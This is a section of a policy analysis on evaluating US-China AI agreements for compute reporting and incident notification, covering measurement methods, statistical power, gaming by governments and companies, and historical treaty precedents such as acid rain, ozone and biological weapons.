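Coverage can also differ depending on whether it is measured in power or computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of IT power. That is 18 per cent of the power of Colossus 2, a giant American site, but because the Huawei site's chips are less efficient, it has only 7 per cent of the computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A government could declare its older sites, leave out its newest ones, and still have respectable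 coverage in megawatts. Evaluators should calculate coverage in both units.

They should also save a dated copy of whatever estimate they use, because estimates get revised. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected an error that had inflated one of its totals by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent (Epoch AI, *Changelog*, 2026). Once governments publish national totals, outside researchers will also use them to improve their own estimates, so a later match between the two would be little evidence that the governments' totals are accurate.

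### Allowing for growth

The declaration and the estimate must refer to the same date. The AI computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If a country's total grows at that rate, a complete list that is six months old covers only 1/√2.5, or 63 per cent, of what the country now has. An evaluator who compared it with a current estimate would wrongly suspect that more than a third was missing.

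Raw totals are also useless as a sign of success, because growth means governments will declare more compute every year whether or not they become more open. The number of chips is a poor guide too. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom's shipments of the AI chips it makes for Google rose by 65 per cent in number but doubled in computing power.

### Did the declarations improve anyone's knowledge?

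The most valuable measure for a reporting treaty is how much more accurate each government's estimate of the other's compute becomes, though outsiders are less likely to see this than any other measure. Before the first exchange, each government's analysts would write down their best estimate of the other side's compute, with a range. They would repeat this every year and later compare the estimates with the best evidence available, such as delayed sales records. If the estimate was 6 gigawatts before the treaty and 9 afterwards, and the best later figure for both dates is 10, the error has fallen from 40 to 10 per cent.

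A narrower range is not enough. A false declaration could make analysts more confident and less accurate.

Analysts' estimates might have improved even without the declaration, because of better satellites or more spies. To test this, a government could give the declaration to only one of two teams that otherwise have the same intelligence. The difference between the teams' errors would be a fair estimate of what the declaration added. This test would cost little and wouldn't need another country for comparison.

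To measure the effect on decisions, officials could keep a short log of each time a declaration changed a plan, prompted a question or settled a doubt, and note what they would have done without it. Such a log can overstate the treaty's usefulness, because staff who run a programme like to show that people use it. An empty log is more convincing evidence that the declarations aren't used, and officials could learn from it early on if the declarations had as few readers as the biological weapons reports.

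### Measures for incident notification

| Measure | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Delay from detection to notice | How quickly companies and governments pass on what they know | Incidents that nobody detected or reported |
| Share of publicly known incidents that parties notified | Whether parties warn each other about events they cannot hide | Whether they warn about events they can hide |
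| Response time in drills | Whether the office works | Whether leaders will use it in a crisis |
| False alarms | Whether warnings waste the recipient's time | Whether senders wait too long for certainty |
| Incidents misread as attacks | Whether warnings prevent dangerous mistakes | Much at all, if there are few incidents |

Delay should be measured in three stages: from the incident to the company's discovery of it, from discovery to the company telling its government, and from then to that government telling the other. In the Australian case, the longest stage was the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the incident. A measure that starts at discovery leaves out that stage and could reward companies for not looking. The average delay also leaves out warnings that were never sent, so a government that reports minor incidents within hours and hides serious ones would still have a very short average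 delay.

To measure the share of incidents notified, evaluators would list the public incidents that met the agreement's trigger and count how many the parties had reported through the channel before the news came out. The total number of incidents, including secret ones, is harder to estimate. Epoch AI faced the same difficulty with chip smuggling and estimated that investigators detect between 10 and 80 per cent of diverted chips. If AI incidents were detected at similar rates, eight known incidents would imply a total of between 10 and 80.

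Comparing two incomplete lists of incidents can give a rough estimate of the total. Suppose the parties notify 10 incidents, the press finds 12, and 6 are on both lists. The parties notified half of the incidents the press found. If they also notified half of all incidents, there were about 20, including 4 on neither list. The real number is probably higher, because a government has more reason to report an incident that journalists are about to find.

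Even a year of successful monthly drills, the frequency the model notification agreement requires, is weak evidence that a channel is reliable. If all 12 succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22 per cent, since a channel that fails that often would have about a 5 per cent chance of passing every test (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05). After five years without a failure, this upper limit falls to about 5 per cent. Unannounced drills at night and on holidays are more useful than scheduled ones. No drill would have predicted the Chinese refusals of 2022 and 2023, because they were political choices.

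A few false alarms are a good sign, because a sender that waits to be sure will often be late. To count incidents misread as attacks, each side would have to record what it first believed and when it changed its mind. The two sides could compare these records in the joint reviews that Godek and Elmgren propose. Governments could also run exercises in which only some teams receive a warning, and compare how often each group mistakes an accident for an attack.

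### The limits of public incident databases

Public databases could supply a count of incidents before an agreement, but they were built for other purposes. When Russo, Orlando and colleagues studied the AI Incident Database for *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025), it held 815 incidents and 3,805 reports about them. The reports come largely from journalism, and the incidents include alleged harms and near misses. Editors decide by hand which reports describe the same event. The count can therefore rise because journalists became more interested in AI or editors caught up with their backlog.

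The OECD's incident monitor has a different problem, which is that it includes news about diplomacy. In May 2026 it listed possible US-China talks about AI as an "AI hazard", a category for plausible future harm (OECD's *US-China Consider Formal AI Talks to Prevent Military and Economic Crises* (2026)). The automated labels were also inconsistent, marking a Wall Street Journal article as a hazard but a Mint article with almost the same headline as background. A week later the monitor added OECD's *US and China Discuss AI Controls to Prevent Cyberattack Risks* (2026), another entry about diplomacy in which no harm had occurred. The number of entries can therefore rise because countries are negotiating about AI safety, even if AI has become no more dangerous.

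The Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology* page argues that these two systems are better suited to public accountability than to government use because their scope and reliability are limited. They can still supply candidate incidents, which a small panel could check against the treaty's notification trigger, using the same rules for the years before and after signing.

Companies' own statistics might fill some gaps, but they are not yet comparable. Gomez and colleagues point out that OpenAI counts users who show mental health risk factors, while Anthropic looks for conversations that could seriously disempower the user. These categories only partly overlap, so nobody can add the figures together or use them to follow a trend across both companies.

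### Why counting disasters will not do

If an agreement halved the number of serious incidents, from four a year to two, evaluators would need about nine years of data from before the signing and another nine from after it to have a good chance of detecting the drop.

The calculation assumes that incidents happen independently and at a steady rate. With T years of data on each side of signing, the evaluators expect 4T incidents before and 2T after, a difference of 2T. The actual counts will vary by chance, and for such events the variance of a count equals its average. The difference therefore has a variance of 4T + 2T = 6T and a standard deviation, the typical size of the chance variation, of √(6T).

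A one-sided 5 per cent test accepts a fall as real only if it exceeds 1.645 standard deviations, a size that chance alone would produce 5 per cent of the time. Evaluators also want 80 per cent power, meaning that a real halving should pass the test four times out of five. For that, the expected difference has to be another 0.842 standard deviations above the line. So

2T = (1.645 + 0.842) × √(6T)

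Squaring both sides gives 4T² ≈ 6.19 × 6T, so T ≈ 9.3 years. The evaluators would expect about 37 incidents in the 9.3 years before signing and 19 in the 9.3 years after.

With three years on each side, the test would detect the halving only about 41 per cent of the time, and with five years about 57 per cent, so a treaty could easily save lives and still fail the test.

Nine years is also too long for the comparison to make sense. If sales of AI computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year, they would be nearly 4,000 times larger by the end of that period. An agreement that kept incidents at four a year through such growth might be a great success. Dividing incidents by the amount of AI in use would help, but there is no agreed measure of AI use.

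Changes in more frequent events can be detected sooner. If near misses fell from 40 a year to 20, the same formula would require less than one year of data on each side. But a notification agreement encourages people to report near misses, so a rise in reports may be a good sign, which makes the count harder to interpret than delay.

### How governments and companies could game the measures

When a number is used to judge compliance, people will find ways to improve it without improving what it is meant to measure. For example, after the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in 2022, Nvidia sold the A800 and H800, which met the new limits, until regulators banned those too. It then sold the H20, a further reduced version. This was legal, and a company could just as legally build data centres slightly below a reporting threshold. If the threshold is 10,000 H100-equivalents,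 evaluators should look for an unusual cluster of sites with 9,000 to 10,000.

The number of declared sites is easy to manipulate because definitions differ. Epoch AI generally treats buildings within about 10 kilometres of each other as one data centre if they share an owner or operator, even if no network connects them. The model reporting agreement combines sites only if they train or run an AI model together. Total capacity is harder to distort if everyone counts only what is operating now. For example, the New Carlisle campus is expected to grow from 1,037 to 1,925 megawatts by 2028. A government that declared the planned figure today could omit another 888-megawatt site and still report the correct total.

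In a notification agreement, a company could shorten its reported delay by claiming that it discovered an incident only when its lawyers finished reviewing it. A government could eliminate false alarms by sending no warnings. Publishing measures in pairs is safer if they are chosen so that cheating to improve one makes the other worse. Delay should be published with the share of incidents notified, and false alarms with late warnings.

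### Secrecy and the missing control group

Outsiders will be able to see whether governments publish their totals and perhaps whether drills took place, but not site lists, intelligence estimates or most warnings. Even commercial facts may be hidden, because companies that rent space in a data centre often keep the arrangement secret. Officials from both parties could review the confidential measures together and publish only the results, such as the median delay or the percentage error in their estimates. Each government could seal its estimates at the start and open them on an agreed date, so that nobody can change them afterwards.

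No other pair of countries is similar enough to the United States and China to serve as a comparison for an agreement between them, but evaluators can make comparisons within each country. The two teams of analysts provide one such comparison. Evaluators can also compare how long the US government takes to warn China with how long it takes to warn countries outside the agreement, or check whether governments pass on incidents that meet the trigger faster than those that narrowly miss it. These last two comparisons are imperfect because a new round-the-clock office might speed up every kind of warning, including those the agreement doesn't cover.

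Written records matter more when there are only two parties. If an official writes that a warning is going out because the treaty requires it, and colleagues had argued against sending it, that single episode is better evidence that the treaty has an effect than a year of punctual reports.

### What to record before entry into force

Evaluators cannot reconstruct most of the starting point afterwards, so the parties should record it before the agreement takes effect:

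- each government's sealed estimate of the other's compute, with a range
- a dated outside estimate, with its units and definitions
- what each government and its companies already publish, since continuing to publish it will not be an achievement of the treaty
- every known incident from the past three years that would have met the trigger, with the delay at each stage
- the results of several test calls on existing lines
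- a forecast of how compute, reporting and delays would change without the agreement

The forecast provides the no-treaty level needed to calculate the Helm–Sprinz score. It will be somewhat wrong, but hindsight can't bias it because it is made before the signing.

### Results that would count as failure

The parties should also agree in advance on what would count as failure, or supporters will be able to explain away any result. The table gives one possible set of criteria, and meeting any one of them would be enough to show that the agreement had failed.

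| Time since entry into force | Compute reporting | Incident notification |
|---|---|---|
| One year | A party has not filed a declaration, or the parties use different units | A party has no staffed office or no law that makes companies report, or answers fewer than 10 of 12 drills within an hour |
| Three years | Coverage is below 0.8 even on the lowest outside estimate, with no good explanation; or analysts who see the declarations do no better than those who don't | Parties notified fewer than half of the public incidents that met the trigger, or usually heard about them from the press first |
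| Five years | No government can name a decision that the declarations changed | Warnings are no faster than the forecast without a treaty, or a party knowingly withheld a warning about a serious incident |

The exact figures are matters of judgment. The first-year criteria concern only offices, laws and paperwork, because little else will have had time to change. By the third year, the agreement should have improved what governments know, and by the fifth it should have affected what they do. In the worked example, coverage could be as high as 0.94, so the government would pass the three-year test, but it would still have to provide an explanation.

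Criteria for judging notification need a minimum number of cases. If only two incidents met the trigger in three years, one missed warning should lead to an inquiry rather than a verdict. If no incidents met it, the result is "not tested", and the parties will have to rely on drills for longer.

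## Do narrow agreements lead to stronger ones or take their place?

Some narrow agreements have led to binding limits within a few years, while others have led to decades of inconclusive talks. Governments quickly strengthened the treaties on acid rain and the ozone layer after alarming scientific findings, when industry had affordable ways to pollute less. They have spent much longer trying to add inspections to the ban on biological weapons and to agree on rules for autonomous weapons. None of these four cases is good evidence that the narrow agreement itself prevented a stronger one.

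### Stepping stone or substitute?

People who expect narrow agreements to lead to stronger ones argue that reporting supplies what later limits will need, such as agreed units, working offices and officials who know their counterparts. *Article III*, part of the draft treaty on the website of the book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, gives a nuclear example. The drafters of the Non-Proliferation Treaty could assign inspections to the IAEA because governments had founded it in 1957, more than a decade earlier, but no such agency exists for AI.

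A Korea Times opinion article, *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), describes a path from voluntary pledges and independent evaluation to binding rules and an international enforcement body. It also calls for companies to slow down first, to allow time to build verification and incident monitoring. Some advocates of a ban also accept small steps. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* allows that governments may prefer to begin with measures that do not yet stop AI research.

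Some people worry that narrow agreements may take the place of stronger ones. A list of data centres may reassure a government that has no good reason to feel safe. Ministers and diplomats have limited time, and may spend it defining terms instead of negotiating limits. Signing an agreement also lets leaders tell worried voters that they have acted. In *What Amodei's call for an AI pause gets wrong*, Ramos raises a similar concern about industry standards, and suspects that the proposals of Anthropic's chief executive may be an effort to pre-empt regulation.

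Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* argues that export controls and testing before release are far too weak for the danger, and calls for a ban instead. That argument could be correct even if weak measures do nothing to delay a ban.

If the stepping-stone view is right, stronger agreements would use the data and offices of earlier, narrow ones and be reached sooner because of them. If the substitute view is right, governments would cite the narrow agreement when they refuse to do more.

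### Acid rain

In October 1967 the Swedish scientist Svante Odén warned in a newspaper that sulphur dioxide from across Europe was making rain more acidic. *Acid rain and air pollution* (Grennfelt, Engleryd and colleagues, 2019) recounts that other governments at the OECD thought sulphur was a local problem that taller chimneys would solve. They reconsidered when the Swedish delegate reminded them that radioactivity from Chinese nuclear tests had travelled between continents.

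Eleven countries then joined a project to measure the pollution. Its researchers calculated how much sulphur each country sent to the others, in tables known as "blame matrices". They reported in 1977 that emissions from abroad measurably affected the air in every European country, and a permanent monitoring programme began the same year.

The 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution set no numerical targets because the main polluters opposed them. A year later, the German scientist Bernhard Ulrich warned that pollution was endangering Europe's forests, and newspapers printed many photographs of dying trees. The alarm was often exaggerated, and scientists had trouble showing that acid rain was the only cause.

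A "club" of willing countries within the convention then aimed to cut sulphur emissions by 30 per cent. The Helsinki Protocol of 1985 made that target binding, with cuts measured from 1980 levels and due by 1993. Countries could refuse the protocol and stay in the convention, and the drafters acknowledged in the preamble (reproduced on the treaty portal InforMEA) that some would.

The monitoring was already running before the convention, and a 1984 protocol gave it secure funding. UNECE (2019) credits the arrangement with building mutual trust, but it has an interest in saying so because it is the UN commission under which governments negotiated the convention. Alarm about forest damage probably explains better than trust why governments accepted cuts in 1985 after rejecting them in 1979, though without the blame matrices they could have argued for longer about whose sulphur was responsible.

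West Germany and some of its neighbours acted almost at once. Several Eastern European governments also signed the protocol, but their countries' emissions fell substantially only when communist rule and much of their heavy industry collapsed around 1990. Estimates of the protocol's own effect on emissions range from none to a 22 per cent reduction after ten years among the countries that ratified it. The higher estimate comes from a synthetic control comparison.

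### The ozone layer

The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed governments to study the ozone layer and exchange information. It did not limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals suspected of destroying ozone, because the United States and the European Community could not agree on how to control them. Two months later, British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which required wealthy countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

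The Vienna Convention's legal duties cannot explain the Montreal Protocol, because the convention only entered into force in 1988, a year after the protocol was adopted. But the Vienna conference had also passed a resolution calling for more talks, with the aim of agreeing on a protocol in 1987, so negotiators had a timetable before they knew about the ozone hole. Replacing the chemicals also looked feasible, because DuPont, the largest manufacturer, said in 1986 that it could sell substitutes within about five years if regulation created a market for them.

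The Vienna talks probably sped up the response to the ozone hole. They are less likely to have caused that response, since the hole would have alarmed governments even without a convention.

### Biological weapons

The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention began submitting yearly reports in 1987, with the patchy results described earlier. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had broken the convention, and in 1995 the parties began negotiating a verification protocol. The draft would have required declarations from laboratories and other sites and allowed inspectors to visit them.

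The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that inspections would expose biodefence work and companies' secrets without catching a determined cheat. The negotiations then collapsed.

These events give the substitute view little support. Washington objected to the inspections themselves, and would have done so even if nobody had ever filed a report. The reports may have made the failure easier to accept, but it is hard to show that they contributed to it. The case also fits poorly with the stepping-stone view, because years of reporting and even a confession by the Russian president did not lead to checks.

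### Autonomous weapons

Since 2014, governments have been meeting under a UN convention on conventional weapons to discuss weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. The convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In 2019 they adopted eleven guiding principles, which are a political commitment.

On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules, according to The Science Diplomat's report that month. Experts have two years to draft a text, but the governments did not decide whether it would be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

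Of the four cases, this one best fits the view that narrow agreements take the place of stronger ones. For over a decade, any government that opposed a ban could tell campaigners that talks were already under way. But the same governments had strong military reasons to refuse a ban, and might have refused just as firmly without the talks. Opponents of landmines grew tired of the same forum in the 1990s and negotiated a ban outside it. The United States, Russia and China have never joined that ban.

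### What drove the stronger agreements

| Case | Narrow agreement | Attempt at something stronger | New evidence of harm | Affordable alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acid rain | Convention, 1979 | Binding sulphur cuts, 1985 | Damaged forests, from 1980 | Cleaner fuel and filters for power stations |
| Ozone | Convention, 1985 | Binding limits on CFCs, 1987 | Antarctic hole, 1985 | Substitutes expected within years |
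| Biological weapons | Yearly reports, from 1987 | Inspections, rejected in 2001 | Russian admission, 1992 | No inspection method that protected secrets well enough for Washington |
| Autonomous weapons | Guiding principles, 2019 | Decision to draft rules, 2026 | Growing use of AI in war | None that armed forces accept |

Four well-known cases cannot show how often narrow agreements grow, but they suggest that evidence of harm is not enough to strengthen an agreement unless governments also have an acceptable way to stop causing the harm. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Advanced AI looks more like such a technology than like a refrigerant, which is a reason to doubt that a compute register alone would lead to a cap.

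For people who want limits on AI, incident notification seems a more promising start than compute reporting. A shared record of incidents would show what had gone wrong and whose system was involved, much as monitoring of sulphur showed both the harm and where it came from. A list of data centres shows only what a country could do.

The Asia Society says the 2024 Geneva talks between the United States and China lapsed after the change of administration in Washington, mainly because the diplomats who staffed them lacked technical capacity and authority over advanced models. It expects the new dialogue to take at least one or two years and to produce several overlapping arrangements rather than a single treaty. These would start with narrow measures on risks both sides recognise, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological misuse.

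Six years passed between the air pollution convention and its first binding cuts. If sales of AI computing power keep growing at their recent rate, quarterly sales will be about 240 times larger after six years. Starting with a narrow agreement and strengthening it later could therefore be much too slow for AI, even though it was quick enough for sulphur.

### Starting with a few committed members

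The sulphur club followed a strategy that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom call "sequential construction" in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998). A few governments that want deep cooperation agree on terms first and admit others later. Downs and colleagues argue that this greatly reduces the trade-off between how many states join and how much the treaty requires of them. They support the argument with the history of the European Union and twenty environmental agreements.

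Suppose seven governments decide by majority vote how many units of pollution each will cut. They would like to cut 9, 8, 7, 4, 3, 2 and 1 units. If all seven negotiate together, the middle preference wins, so each cuts 4 units and the total is 28. If the three that want the largest cuts start alone, they settle on 8 each, for a total of 24. If one more government later joins on the founders' terms, the total rises to 32.

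The founders need a rule to stop newcomers from voting to weaken the figure. They could require every member's consent to any change, as Article 9 of the model reporting agreement does for thresholds, but that would also let one newcomer block a stricter figure.

Newcomers also need a reason to accept terms they dislike. The European Union could offer access to its market, and some governments may be able to do the same with AI. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for countries such as India, Japan and Brazil to admit AI companies to their combined markets only if the companies accept pre-release testing and independent audits. The group would also set up common incident reporting.

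The strategy has a weakness when applied to compute reporting. A club without the United States and China could declare at most about a tenth of the world's AI computing power, so the founders would learn little from each other's declarations while they waited.

### Clauses that help a treaty grow

A **review conference** gives supporters of stronger terms a fixed date to prepare for. Parties to the Montreal Protocol must reassess its controls at least every four years, and they tightened those controls at the first opportunity, in 1990. But a date does not guarantee results. Under the Paris Agreement, governments owed new climate plans in February 2025, but only 57 of 194 parties had submitted one by September (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*).

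An **adjustable annex** holds the details that will go out of date, so the parties can change them without ratifying a new treaty. The Montreal Protocol lets a two-thirds majority, with enough support from both rich and poor countries, speed up cuts in chemicals the treaty already covers. The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it. The United States and China would be unlikely to accept such a vote on compute thresholds. They might let experts update the list of chips and conversion factors, but not the threshold itself.

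Follow-on talks are the most direct way to strengthen a treaty over time, and the Vienna resolution shows that they can work. But as the earlier signing example showed, they can also deter a government that opposes limits from signing. Such a government would more easily accept a mandate to discuss "further measures" after two years than one to negotiate a cap. The talks on autonomous weapons show the risk of leaving both the goal and the deadline vague.

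### Expiry and withdrawal

An expiry date forces governments to decide whether to renew, strengthen or drop an agreement. It can also leave them with no agreement, as when New START expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Finke warns that interest groups can time their lobbying to the expiry date, and that developers who expect a limit to lapse may spend its final months preparing to race ahead.

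Finke proposes a cap on training compute rather than a reporting treaty, but the proposal shows how exit terms can influence where an agreement leads. The cap would last five years, while a new organisation worked out the conditions under which governments could safely relax it, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the parties had not agreed on those conditions by then, they could extend the cap for two years or let it expire.

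Finke takes the idea of specifying terms later from the 1985 Vienna Convention. In that case governments did research first and imposed limits afterwards, but Finke would impose limits first because AI develops much faster than ozone depletion did.

A notification treaty could supply some of the evidence for relaxing a cap. Finke considers the absence of AI incidents a weak sign of safety, since systems built under a cap may behave well even if more powerful ones would not. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could also cause incidents deliberately.

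The agreements that Finke surveys have very different exit terms:

| Agreement | Term, or earliest exit | Notice of withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | About 14 years | 2 years |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | 3 months |
| Vienna Convention on ozone, 1985 | Exit possible after 4 years | 1 year |
| START I, 1991 | 15 years, then 5-year extensions | 6 months |
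| New START, 2010 | 10 years, plus up to 5 | 3 months |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Exit possible after 3 years | 1 year |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Unlimited | 12 months |

Finke recommends that an AI cap require four months' notice of withdrawal, based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre for them. Members should be able to withdraw in time to stay ahead. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a longer notice period could hold members back while the outsider caught up. Four months is at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study, so most of those agreements require more notice.

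The estimate depends on how quickly companies can build, and Finke notes that construction could speed up. If no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. That would restrict the parties, because under the general law of treaties a party cannot leave a treaty with no withdrawal clause unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw.

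This reasoning does not apply to a reporting treaty, whose members can build whatever they like without leaving. If one does leave, the others lose information. With yearly declarations and four months' notice, a government could time its withdrawal to avoid filing another declaration. Drafters could require a year's notice or, more simply, a final declaration on the day of departure. Neither would help much if a government just stopped reporting, as Russia did in 2023.

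### A standards body instead of a treaty

Trager (2026), who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, proposed in *Foreign Affairs* that governments avoid slow treaty negotiations by founding an AI standards body through a summit declaration. The body would set safety standards for members to write into their own laws, and certify the countries that had done so. Members would trade AI technology only with certified countries. Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) had already proposed certifying countries in this way and applying export controls on AI hardware to the rest.

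The main model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering. Trager recounts that it began in 1989 with a short paragraph in a G7 declaration. It judges whether each country's laws and regulators are adequate, rather than inspecting banks itself, and puts countries that fall short on a grey list or a black list. Banks often avoid blacklisted countries altogether, because mishandling a risky client can bring enormous fines. Membership has grown from 16 to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have promised to apply the standards. A commentary in Fortune (2026) by a former evaluator of those standards also recommends the model, because it changed behaviour without decades of waiting for ratification.

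An AI body could start with a narrow standard, such as a law that makes companies report incidents. Trager points out that the body could check whether the United States has such a law by reading American statutes and executive orders, without sending anyone to California. It could also collect data from the companies that supply computing power. But the standards Trager has in mind go well beyond reporting. They might forbid the development of models that pose serious biological risks, and allow AI to improve itself only under strict supervision. So a body founded by a political commitment could end up imposing such restrictions through national law.

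Under Trager's proposal, countries in the chip supply chain could put pressure on those that refuse to join. The Netherlands could withhold the machines that print advanced chips, South Korea could withhold memory, and Japan and Taiwan could withhold materials. Trager thinks the United States and China would probably join, particularly if their trading partners did.

The task force's treatment of the United States in 2026 bears on that prediction. Just Security's *The Financial Action Task Force* notes that the United States has stayed in while leaving many other international bodies, and that evaluators spent March assessing the country. But Bullough, in *Can a Task Force set up to punish the little guy*, says the Trump administration has broken an American promise to make the ownership of shell companies more transparent, and doubts that the task force can do much about it. An AI body would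 have the same difficulty on a larger scale, because countries that refused to trade with the United States would lose access to most of the leading models and chips. The threat of cutting off trade would therefore work much better against small countries than against the United States, the country that matters most.

Certifying countries by reading their statutes also has limits, because a country could pass a good reporting law, never enforce it, and still be certified.

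In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that governments can constrain how developers build and release frontier AI in ways that permit verification, reporting and independent audits. Reporting would then be evidence that developers were obeying those limits.
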